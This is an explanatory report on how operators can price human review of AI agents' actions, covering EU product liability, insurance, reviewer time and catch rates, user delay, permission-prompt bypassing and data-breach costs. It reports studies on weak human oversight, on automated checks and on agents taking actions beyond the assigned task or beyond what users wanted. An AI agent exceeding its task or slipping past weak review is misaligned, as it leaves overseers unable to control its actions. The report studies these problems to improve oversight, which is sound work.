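No-fault liability applies regardless of how much care the defendant took. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends it to software, including AI systems, whether the software runs on a customer's device or through the cloud, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. The rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*.

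The directive doesn't cover every kind of harm:

| Harm to an individual | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | Covered |
| Psychological harm | Covered if medically recognised and certified, and if it affects the person's general health |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Covered, including the cost of restoring it, unless the person uses the data for work, even in part |
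| Leaked data or invasion of privacy | Not covered by itself |
| Purely financial loss | Not covered by itself |

A person who can restore the lost files from a free backup does not automatically have a loss to claim. Companies can't claim at all. The claimant must also show that the product was defective, but if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can require them to show only that a defect was likely.

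If the invented firm operated in Europe, a patient who fell ill after a wrong cancellation might therefore have a claim against the agent's developer. The 5,000 customers whose records leaked would have to rely on data protection law instead. The directive leaves claims under other laws intact, so this difference doesn't mean that European lawmakers think leaks are harmless.

The developer doesn't usually set the approval rule, so this liability may reach the operator only indirectly. An operator that substantially modifies the software and puts it into service counts as a manufacturer itself. A developer that has compensated someone can also pursue other businesses liable for the same damage. Otherwise, the developer has to influence reviews through its contract with the operator or the product's design.

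### What insurance covers

Most insurance for agents' mistakes comes from policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Trout and colleagues estimate that this "silent" coverage made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents as of March 2026. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures agents and would profit if buyers thought their existing policies inadequate. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, notes this criticism, but also cites research by the broker Willis showing that professional liability insurers moved away from silent coverage between January 2025 and January 2026, towards either covering AI explicitly or excluding it completely.

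Many insurers have chosen to exclude AI harms. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. The standard definition includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", which is broad enough to include most customer service agents. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed.

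The law firm Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for now, because many insurers treat AI as another cause of familiar events such as data breaches. That may be changing, as *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) reports sweeping AI exclusions in cyber renewals as well. The invented firm might therefore have cover for the leaked records but none for the injured patient. The $40 refund loss is probably too small to claim.

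Some insurers sell explicit AI cover, as an addition to an existing policy or on its own. Trout and colleagues found standalone policies for failures such as fabricated answers and data leaks, with limits of up to $50 million, but described them as expensive and often narrow. Toyoda and Loh (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that some threats fall outside conventional private insurance altogether. They used insurers' public statements, so the contracts themselves may differ.

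### Whether premiums can serve as prices

An operator cannot avoid estimating L by reading it from an insurance quote, because a premium combines several quantities. In the formula Trout and colleagues propose, the insurer multiplies the severity of a loss by its probability and by how much the customer uses the agent, then adjusts for the system and the sector. Finally, it adds a loading for losses that could affect many customers at once and allows for profit.

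Suppose an insurer charges the invented firm $30,000 a year, keeps a fifth as profit and makes no other adjustments, so it expects to pay $24,000 in claims. If it expects ten wrong actions, the price of each is $2,400, and if it expects forty, the price is $600. The firm can't recover L from the premium unless it knows the insurer's estimate of p, which may be poor. Trout and colleagues say loss data are scarce and suggest testing the agent to fill the gap.

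Even a well-informed premium would price only the claims that the insurer might have to pay. It would leave out harm to people who never sue, losses above the policy's limit, and anything the policy excludes. It could also overstate harm, because insurers charge extra when many claims could arrive at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of simultaneous claims, although this doesn't make any single injury worse.

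Insurance can also partly reverse the effect of liability law. If a policy pays everything above the first $1,000, the operator in the $51,000 example again has a private loss of $1,000 and a threshold of 0.5%, unless its premium depends on what it reviews.

The difference between insurance quotes with and without human review is more useful than either quote alone. If reviewing 10,000 actions costs $50,000 and lowers the premium by $60,000, the operator should review them even if it ignores outsiders' losses. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for good security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. Trout and colleagues want insurers to price agents' safeguards in the same way. Until such discounts are common, premiums are at best a check on an operator's estimate of its private loss.

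### Counting outsiders when the law does not require it

Some harm will cost the operator nothing, even after accounting for liability and insurance. People disagree about whether the operator should still count this harm because they disagree about what firms are for, which can't be settled by arithmetic.

One argument against counting outsiders' losses is that the operator has to pay for the reviews. In the example with 10,000 actions, reviews cost the operator $50,000 and save it $10,000, so it gives up $40,000 to protect outsiders. A competitor that skips those reviews can charge less. Managers who order them are spending the owners' money on a purpose the owners may not share, and they are guessing at the value of other people's injuries with no authority to do so. A legislature can hear from everyone affected and bind all the competitors at once. Also, not every loss to an outsider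 deserves a review. If the agent serves customers so well that a competitor loses business, the customers gain most of what the competitor loses.

However, outsiders can't buy the review themselves, and most won't know that the agent exists until it harms them. Leaving them out also amounts to guessing that their injuries are worth zero. Counting their losses may even benefit the owners. Trout and colleagues point out that one court ruling can change the duty of care for a whole class of businesses overnight, and customers may leave a firm that harms outsiders.

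The objection about cost is serious for a firm with thin margins, but it is weaker when outsiders stand to lose a lot, because a review can then be justified even if the firm values their losses less than its own. In the example, a review is worth $5 at a 0.1% error probability once L exceeds $5,000. The operator's own loss is $1,000, so it should review the action if it counts more than $4,000, or 8%, of the outsiders' $50,000 loss. If outsiders stood to lose only $2,000, a review would be worth $5 only above an error probability of about 0.17%, even with their losses counted in full, and the operator could let the action through.

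## Pricing the reviewer's time

The comparison needs a price for the review cost c as well as the loss L. At the invented medical equipment firm, the reviewer's share of the $5 is $3, for three minutes at $60 an hour. An operator calculating its own figure needs the right number of minutes and the right hourly rate, though sometimes an hourly rate is the wrong way to price the reviewer's time.

### From wages to full cost

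The simplest way to price a reviewer's time is to multiply the minutes spent by an hourly rate. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, priced human checks of a content moderation system this way and compared that cost with the business lost when customers leave because of undetected errors. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error. If reviewers made no mistakes, a review would be worth its cost only when the system was more than 64% likely to be wrong.

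*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, used median wages to price reviewers' time. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess one finished piece of work, at a cost of $86. Patwardhan and colleagues warned that this cost was probably too low, because the experts they recruited were unusually experienced.

Wages also leave out much of what an employer pays. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), American private employers paid an average of $32.82 an hour in wages and $14.07 in benefits in June 2026, or $46.89 in total. The total was $54.00 for full-time private workers and $66.45 for state and local government workers. Three minutes of the average full-time private worker's time cost $1.85 in wages, or $2.70 with benefits. If software, office space and supervision add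 $6 an hour to the $54.00, the result is the invented firm's "fully loaded" rate of $60.

The official figures are per hour worked, so they already account for paid leave but not for time between reviews. If the firm's reviewers spend 45 minutes of each hour reviewing, an hour of reviewing costs $80 and a three-minute review costs $4.

*ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software projects that use agents, multiplies the number of reviews by their average length and the fully loaded rate, then adds the cost of redoing rejected work. An approval rule should include only the cost of redoing work that was rejected by mistake, because the baseline for L already accounts for the rest.

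### How long a review takes

Review times depend mostly on what the reviewer has to look at. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 34 people approve or deny all 18 of a simulated personal assistant's actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. They took 142 seconds to review all 18, or about 8 seconds per action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 approval decisions each and varied how much the approval screen showed about the agent's earlier steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a technology firm judged whether an agent had completed whole web research tasks correctly.

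| What people checked | Time | Cost at $60 an hour | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action, short description | About 8 s | $0.13 | Blocked 59.6% of actions beyond the task | Yan |
| One action, plain prompt | 16.3 s | $0.27 | Stopped 45.0% of unsafe actions | Hossain and colleagues |
| One action, full log | 38.6 s | $0.64 | Stopped 67.5% of unsafe actions | Hossain and colleagues |
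| One action, summary of its consequences | 33.2 s | $0.55 | Stopped 75.8% of unsafe actions | Hossain and colleagues |
| A finished web task | 221 to 233 s | $3.69 to $3.88 | Judged 73% to 77% of tasks correctly | *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* |
| A finished professional document or file | 109 min | $109 | Catch rate not measured | Patwardhan and colleagues |

The times from Hossain and colleagues are medians, and the others are averages. The invented firm's three minutes are closer to the time to review a finished task than a single action. That is reasonable if the reviewer has to open the customer's order history, but too long if the reviewer only reads a prompt. Checking a phone agent could take longer. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that a person needs six to eight minutes to score a five-minute session.

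Activity logs are a poor substitute for timing reviewers. SyFI TraceLab analysed 338,000 tool calls by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that time spent outside the command averaged 1.38 seconds, with a median of 0.16. Few of those calls can have waited for a person, so the average is a poor estimate of how long an approval takes. To measure that, an operator needs to record when each prompt appears and when the reviewer decides.

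Long reviews also limit how much time an agent can save. Using the GDPval figures, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates that review takes 27% of the time an expert would need to do the whole task. If an expert reviews every output, the work can't get more than about 3.7 times faster, even if the AI produces its drafts instantly.

### What else the reviewer could be doing

The hourly rate is the right price when the operator can buy more or less reviewer time at that rate. Over a single shift it usually can't, so the better price is the opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever the reviewer would otherwise do. If the reviewer would otherwise sit idle, the firm pays the wage anyway, and three minutes of review cost almost nothing extra. If a billing specialist would otherwise do work worth $180 an hour to the firm, three minutes of review cost $9, even if the specialist's fully loaded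 rate is $120 an hour.

When reviewers are fully booked, reviewing one action means not reviewing another. The price of their time is then the value of the displaced review. Economists call this a shadow price because it comes from the scarcity of reviewers' time and nobody is billed for it.

Suppose one of the invented firm's reviewers has an hour, enough for 20 reviews, and catches every error. Thirty refunds are waiting and will go through unchecked unless the reviewer gets to them. Reviewing any of the ten large refunds would prevent an expected loss of $30. Each of the other twenty has a 30% chance of causing a $40 loss, so reviewing one would prevent an expected loss of $12. The reviewer should check all ten large refunds and ten of the others.

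If a manager now adds one more case, one of the $12 reviews is dropped. The firm loses $12 of protection but saves the customer whose review was dropped a $2 wait, so the reviewer's three minutes cost $10. That $10 replaces the $3 in wages, which the firm pays either way. Adding the new customer's $2 wait brings c to $12, so a refund with a 20% chance of being wrong (an expected loss of $8) is no longer worth reviewing.

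| Who reviews the refund | Reviewer's time | Review cost, with the $2 wait | Threshold for a $40 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle reviewer | $0 | $2 | 5% |
| Ordinary reviewer at $60 an hour | $3 | $5 | 12.5% |
| Specialist at $120 an hour | $6 | $8 | 20% |
| Specialist with other work worth $180 an hour | $9 | $11 | 27.5% |
| Ordinary reviewer with a full queue | $10 | $12 | 30% |

A shadow price that stays high is a reason to hire more reviewers. In the example, ten refunds worth reviewing go unchecked. Another half hour of reviewer time would cost $30 and prevent $120 of expected loss, or $100 after subtracting the cost of the customers' waits. As the firm hires more reviewers, the price of their time should fall back towards $3.

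Reviewer time can be far scarcer than this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. These checks happen after the agent has acted, but they take up reviewers' time in the same way. When people read only one flagged transcript in 2,000, the main loss from reading an unimportant one is that a more important one goes unread.

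For queues that delay cases instead of dropping them, *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) splits the cost of sending a case to a person into a fixed labour cost and a congestion cost that grows with the queue. In an example from *Queue & AI*, risky cases become more common and take up so much reviewer time that the best threshold for review rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Moderately risky cases that reviewers would previously have checked then go through unchecked. An operator should charge a review either for the reviews it displaces or for the cases it delays, depending on how its queue works, because charging for both would count the same minutes twice.

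### When a cheap review misses errors

The hourly cost of a reviewer matters less if the reviewer approves nearly everything. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 professional testers it had paid, through a research vendor, to do a coding task with its agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands (143 of 1,053), while the automated check in auto mode blocked 89% (937). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

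The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The 89% does not measure how often the check blocks safe commands, which also takes up users' time.

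People caught far more errors in some other experiments. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which the average player caught two threats in three. But about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, 39% of the actions in Yan's simulation went beyond the task, and half of the actions in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe. The testers in Anthropic's study saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to most real work. The experiments differ in other ways too, but a catch rate measured where errors are common is probably too high for a reviewer who rarely sees one.

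Some evidence suggests that reviewers also become less careful over months of real work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's record, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and the median time before a review arrived grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so the agents may simply have improved. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

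Missed errors raise the price of each error caught, which is the cost of a review divided by the chance that the review catches an error (p × d). If one action in 1,000 is wrong and each review takes $3 of a reviewer's time, the firm spends $3,000 for each wrong action that reaches a reviewer. At a 13.6% catch rate, it spends about $22,000 for each error caught. The last column applies the same catch rates to the invented $40 refund loss, with the full $5 review cost.

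| Catch rate | Reviewer cost per caught error | Threshold for a $40 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60,000 | Never worth reviewing |
| 13.6% | About $22,000 | 92% |
| 17% | About $17,600 | 74% |
| 89% | About $3,400 | 14% |

### Fewer reviews or better ones

A low catch rate can raise p* so far that many reviews cost more than they save. If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, a $5 review of a refund with a 20% chance of being wrong prevents only $1.09 of the $8 expected loss. The firm should drop that review or improve it. Dropping some reviews may also improve the rest, because reviewers may be more attentive when they see fewer prompts and a larger share of them involve errors.

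For a large loss, improving the review is usually the better choice. If a wrong action costs $50,000 and one in 1,000 actions is wrong, a review that catches 13.6% of wrong actions prevents $6.80 of expected loss, and a review that catches 89% prevents $44.50. The firm could pay up to $37.70 more for the better review.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a more informative approval screen helps reviewers catch an agent's errors. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent has copied raw invoice rows into the file. A plain prompt shows an approved recipient and an ordinary file name. The more informative screen also shows the user's original restriction and explains what the file contains. Reviews took about 17 seconds longer with this screen than with the plain prompt, and reviewers caught 76% of errors instead of 45%. If reviewers' time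 costs $60 an hour and one action in 1,000 is wrong, the extra time costs about $900 for each additional error caught.

That price is too low, because people using the improved screen also refused more of the safe actions (14.2%, up from 8.3%). With errors that rare, the firm would get about 190 extra mistaken refusals for each additional error caught. If each mistaken refusal cost $5 to sort out, the price would roughly double. This estimate is rough because it rests on a difference of seven decisions out of 120, and participants who saw so many unsafe actions may have been unusually suspicious.

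Adding a human reviewer after an automated check can be expensive. In Anthropic's study, the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. At $3 a review and one wrong action in 1,000, each of those catches would cost over $500,000. Six is too few for a precise estimate, but a reviewer who follows an automated check should be good at finding the errors it misses.

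Weaker reviewers can also lead an operator to order more reviews. *READY or Not* (2026) found that cutting the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to about 76%. Unlike the cost rule, that test required systems to reach a fixed level of reliability, so operators had to make up for weaker reviews by ordering more of them.

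An operator has to measure d, because it can't be inferred from approval rates or reviewers' confidence. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, which could mean they are careless or nearly all the commands are safe. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a redesigned screen made little difference to accuracy but made people more confident, especially when they accepted a wrong result. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect. For the invented firm, 100 planted refunds would cost $300 in reviewer time and measure the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The firm should spread them over many shifts, since a sudden run of obvious errors would make its reviewers more alert.

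## Pricing delay and interruption for users

The other $2 of the invented firm's $5 review cost accounts for the customer's delay. A customer who asks for a refund waits about 20 minutes for a reviewer's decision, but spends most of that time on something else. The firm assumes the wait takes up two minutes of the customer's attention, and prices those minutes at $60 an hour.

Besides making users wait, an approval step can break their concentration, delay work that loses value when it is late, or annoy them until they switch the checks off.

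### The wait itself

American transport planners price people's time when deciding whether a road or rail project is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) values personal travel time at $21.80 an hour in 2024 dollars. Its worked example is a level crossing that holds up 1,000 cars a day for two minutes each. With an average of 1.52 people per car, the delay costs $403,155 a year, although each person loses only about 73 cents' worth of time per delay.

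The US federal values price an hour of waiting at twice an hour of travel, or $43.60, according to a summary by Caltrans (2026), California's transport department. An older USDOT memorandum used the same ratio, with local personal travel at 50% of earnings and waiting at 100%. USDOT (2024) applies the double rate only where a project changes the waiting itself.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also bases its values for time on wages. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) takes the median American wage of $24.43 an hour, subtracts about 17% for tax, and values unpaid time at $20.27 an hour. The default for time at work is a fully loaded rate of twice the pre-tax wage, or $48.86 an hour for the median worker.

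By these standards, $60 an hour is generous for a customer sitting at home. But the number of minutes the firm counts matters more than the rate:

| How the firm prices the customer's wait | Cost to the customer | Review cost | Threshold for a $40 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes at $20.27 an hour | $0.68 | $3.68 | 9.2% |
| 2 minutes at $60 an hour | $2.00 | $5.00 | 12.5% |
| All 20 minutes at $20.27 an hour | $6.76 | $9.76 | 24.4% |
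| All 20 minutes at $43.60 an hour | $14.53 | $17.53 | 43.8% |

The bottom row would suit a customer who has to stay on the phone until the reviewer decides, like a passenger who can't leave the bus stop. A customer who can close the chat and get a message later loses far less time. The firm can measure how long customers wait from its logs, but it has to ask some of them what they did in the meantime to find out how much of that time they lost.

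### Broken concentration

A programmer who supervises a coding agent may answer an approval prompt in seconds and then need several minutes to get back into other work. At $60 an hour, five lost minutes cost $5, far more than the few cents' worth of time spent reading the prompt.

Horvitz and Apacible's *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003) priced interruptions by asking people how many dollars they would pay to avoid one. The amount depends on what the person is doing, which software can only estimate. The expected cost of an interruption is therefore the average of the dollar amounts for each state the person might be in, weighted by how likely each state is.

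Suppose a programmer would pay $0.50 to avoid a prompt when idle, $2 when moderately busy and $6 when deep in a problem (invented figures). If the chances of these states are 50%, 30% and 20%, a prompt costs $2.05 on average. If the agent holds the prompt until the programmer closes a file, and the chances become 80%, 15% and 5%, the average cost falls to $1.00. Holding the prompt is worthwhile if the extra delay costs less than $1.05.

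To estimate the states, Horvitz and Apacible filmed people at work for five hours each and had them label stretches of the video as low, medium or high cost. They then trained a model for each person to predict the labels from computer activity, calendars, sound and a camera. In the two cases they reported in detail, the models were right 73% and 64% of the time, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing the most common label. When tested on the other person, the models were right only 28% and 32% of the time, so an operator can't assume that one user's pattern fits everyone. *Bayesphone* describes a simpler approach, in which users label the meetings in their calendars and give a dollar value for avoiding a ringing phone at each level.

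People said they would pay these prices, but they were not actually charged. An operator could instead measure lost time by comparing how fast people work just after a prompt with how fast they work without interruptions. *Interruptions in the Tower of London Task*, by Hodgetts and Jones, found that people were slower at a puzzle when they broke off to answer reasoning questions than when they worked straight through. The operator needs its own measurements, because a laboratory puzzle can't show how many minutes a programmer or a nurse would lose. It should also use only one of the two methods for each prompt, because a person who would pay $2 to avoid an interruption has probably already included the lost time in that price.

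### Work that loses value when it is late

An hourly rate prices the time of the person who waits, but not whatever else the delay holds up. Guidance from Britain's Department for Transport had this problem with freight. It valued a faster journey by the cost of employing the driver, which would be a poor guide to the cost of delay if the lorry were carrying medical equipment. The department introduced new evidence on freight in May 2026.

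To price a delay, an operator has to estimate how much less the same result would be worth an hour or a day later. This loss often jumps at a deadline. Suppose a patient of the invented firm reports that a breathing device has failed, and the agent proposes to send a replacement on the day's last van. If the patient doesn't need one, the trip wastes $100. Ignoring delay, a $5 review by a reviewer who is always right is worthwhile if the chance that the trip is unnecessary exceeds 5%. But the van leaves in 10 minutes and a review takes 20, so if the agent waits for the review, a patient who does need the device will go without it until tomorrow.

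HHS's price for a quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life in full health, fits this case. Kearsley's central value is $726,000 at a 3% discount rate. HHS derives it from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If going without the device lowers the patient's quality of life by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a day's delay costs 0.2 × $726,000 / 365, or about $398. This estimate excludes any risk of lasting injury.

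The delay harms the patient only if the agent was right to send the device. The review therefore costs $5 plus (1 − p) × $398, and it is worthwhile when

100p > 5 + 398(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 81%. HHS's low and high values for a life year would put the threshold at 67% or 87%. Any of these would let nearly every such delivery go unchecked. If the same request arrived in the morning, with hours to spare, the threshold would be 5% again.

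Sending all urgent deliveries to review, whatever the time, would be a bad rule for this firm. The firm could move them to the front of the reviewers' queue. It could also let the van leave and check the order during the trip, if somebody can still call the driver back.

### When an agent should ask

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) presents a model that combines waiting, interruption and lateness in one calculation. In the model, an agent lacks some information, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept for a purchase. The agent can search past records or ask the manager, who oversees several agents and is free in any given period with probability *a*.

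Sending a question costs κ for the interruption, and answering it costs η for the manager's time. Each period of delay costs w, and each search costs s. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, also subtracts interrupting and asking as separate costs.

In the simplest case, the agent has finished all its other work and has already sent the question, but the manager is busy. If another search succeeds, the agent can withdraw the question. That saves the answer fee and an expected wait of 1/a periods. With q as the chance that the next search succeeds, the agent should search again when

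q(η + w/a) > s.

Wang and colleagues give an example that is easy to read in dollars. Delay costs $1 per period, an answer costs $1, a search costs $0.10, and the manager is free half the time. A successful search therefore saves $1 + $1/0.5, or $3. The records contain the information with probability 60%, and if it is there, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. Every failure makes it more likely that the records don't have it, so q falls:

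| Failed searches so far | Chance the next one succeeds | Expected saving from a $0.10 search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | $0.90 |
| 1 | 21.4% | $0.64 |
| 2 | 13.6% | $0.41 |
| 3 | 7.9% | $0.24 |
| 4 | 4.3% | $0.13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | $0.07 |

Once it has asked, the agent should keep searching until five attempts have failed, then wait. The interruption fee κ doesn't affect this stopping point, because the agent has already incurred it, but it does affect when the agent should ask. If an interruption costs $1.50 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. At $3 it should ask after one failed search, at $8 after three, and at $60 after six.

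An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because the manager can answer while it works. In another of their examples, adding one unit of work raises the chance from 50% to 75% that the manager has to answer, but asking sooner is still the cheapest policy. An operator that judges agents by how seldom they ask would penalise the better choice.

When several agents share one manager, each answer also delays the other agents. Suppose two agents can do nothing until they get an answer, waiting costs $4 per period for one and $1 for the other, and the manager is free half the time. The manager should answer the $4 agent first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, which costs $2. If the agents can search for answers themselves, the manager should consider more than urgency. Wang and colleagues describe an urgent agent that will probably find its answer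 in the records and a less urgent one that probably won't. With only these two, the manager should help the urgent one first. If a third agent that can't find its answer by searching joins them, the manager should start with the less urgent of the original two while the urgent one searches.

In a test on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy based on these delay prices had costs 18% to 31% lower on average than those of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agent knows all the probabilities, so real savings may be smaller.

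An agent can't find a human's approval in old records the way it can find a missing fact, but it can look for evidence that lowers its probability of error. If the invented firm's agent is 20% likely to be wrong about a refund, and rereading the order history brings that below the 12.5% threshold for review, the agent has saved the firm a $5 review with a search.

### Users who switch the checks off

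Some users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Users who keep the prompts approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people object when a question seems worth their time, though plans may also be wrong more often than commands. Claude also presents a plan at a natural pause, before starting work, and a user can reject it over taste.

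When users bypass approval prompts, the system as a whole catches fewer dangerous commands. If users who saw a prompt stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, and a quarter of sessions had no prompts, manual approval would stop about 10% of dangerous commands overall.

Automated checks avoid most of the delay and interruption for users. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, and a wrong block usually leads to one retry by the agent, with no wait for a person. The check also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic describes it as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise bypass permission prompts, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

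Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users who adopted the automated check ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. If the check caused the whole difference and users worked the same hours, each change would take 20% less time, saving 96 minutes of an eight-hour day. For a programmer who would otherwise see 100 prompts a day, that would be almost a minute per prompt, or $0.96 at $60 an hour. The volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues took about 16 seconds to answer a plain prompt, so most of that minute would have to come from waiting and broken concentration.

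The true figure is probably lower. Users chose whether to adopt the check, and those who did may already have been the heaviest users or had work that splits easily into small changes. Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison group or any adjustment for these differences. Pull requests also vary in size, so 25% more of them doesn't necessarily mean 25% more work. An operator could get a better estimate by giving automated checks to a random half of its teams for a month.

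Bypassing can make a stricter rule check fewer actions. Suppose the invented firm's own staff also use an agent, and can switch its reviews off. The agent proposes 1,000 actions a day. The riskiest 200 have an expected loss of $40 each, the next 400 have an expected loss of $6 each, and the rest have almost none. A review costs $5 and catches every error. By the threshold rule, the firm should review the riskiest 600. But suppose 10% of staff bypass a rule that covers 200 actions, and 75% bypass one that covers 600:

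| Rule | Actions checked | Loss prevented | Cost of reviews | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the riskiest 200 | 180 | $7,200 | $900 | $6,300 |
| Review the riskiest 600 | 150 | $2,600 | $750 | $1,850 |

The stricter rule adds 400 reviews worth only $1 each, and it leads some staff to bypass review even for their riskiest actions, where each review is worth $35. It would beat the looser rule only if fewer than about 15% of staff bypassed it. The firm could remove the bypass switch, but staff would then face the full delay and interruption of every prompt, and some might stop using the agent. If the firm keeps the switch, it should track how many people use it each time the rule changes, because a rise from 10% to 15% would cancel the gain.

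## Pricing leaked personal data

The agent at the hypothetical medical equipment firm can send out a file of 5,000 customer records. If the file goes to the wrong person, the firm has to investigate, tell the customers and perhaps compensate them, and the customers lose some of their privacy. To calculate a review threshold, the firm needs one figure that covers both its own costs and the customers' loss of privacy.

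### A flat price per record

The usual shortcut is to multiply the number of leaked records by a flat price per record. The price often comes from *Cost of a Data Breach*, an annual study for which the research firm Ponemon Institute interviews organisations that have had a breach and IBM analyses the answers. In the 2026 edition, the average breach across 602 organisations cost $4.99 million, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The American average was $11.5 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

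Neither summary includes a price per record, but IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) puts the cost at $160 for each record of customers' personal information, down from $179 the year before. At that price, leaking the invented firm's file would cost $800,000.

Dividing the average cost of a breach by the average number of records exposed gives a price per record. In India, the average breach cost 255 million rupees and exposed 39,500 records, according to IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026), which comes to about 6,460 rupees per record. The price depends on the averaging method. If a leak of 3,000 records costs $1 million and a leak of 100,000 costs $5 million (invented figures), dividing the total cost by the total number of records gives $58 per record. Averaging the two leaks' own per-record costs, $333 and $50, gives $192. Both prices would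 greatly underestimate the cost of the smaller leak.

The 2025 edition of IBM's report covers only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, and IBM warns against applying the per-record price to leaks of millions. IBM also acknowledges that the 600 organisations weren't a random sample, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and it believes the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. Health care had the highest average cost of any industry, $7.42 million, but this is a weak reason for the invented firm to use a higher price. Health care made up only 2% of the sample, or about 12 organisations, and IBM defines it as hospitals and clinics.

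The $4.44 million average in the 2025 edition has four parts: $1.47 million for detecting and investigating the breach, $1.38 million for lost business, $1.20 million for the response, and $0.39 million for notifying people. An operator that prices lost customers separately, as damage to its reputation, should subtract the 31% that is lost business to avoid double counting. If the same share applies to the $160 average per customer record, that figure falls to about $110.

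### How far off the flat price is

The Cyentia Institute, a research firm that studies cyber risk, has argued for years against flat per-record prices. Its *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) applied an earlier Ponemon price of $150 per record to nearly 1,000 incidents for which both the losses and the number of records were public. The price underestimated losses in 508 cases, by a total of $5.2 billion, and overestimated them in 458 cases, by a total of $1.7 trillion.

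The second total is weaker evidence against the $150 price than it seems, because nearly all of the $1.7 trillion must come from leaks far larger than the price was meant for. At $150 per record, the cost of a 100,000-record leak can't be overstated by more than $15 million. People do misuse the price in this way, however. Cyentia cites a $5 trillion loss figure from a cloud security report, apparently calculated by multiplying $150 by 33 billion exposed records.

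The Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration per record* offers a fairer test, limited to leaks within the range of sizes that Ponemon studies. Even there, an estimate based on the flat price has about a 74% chance of being off by at least 100% and about a 37% chance of being off by at least tenfold. If the error is a percentage of the actual loss, errors this large must be overestimates, because no estimate can fall short by more than the whole loss.

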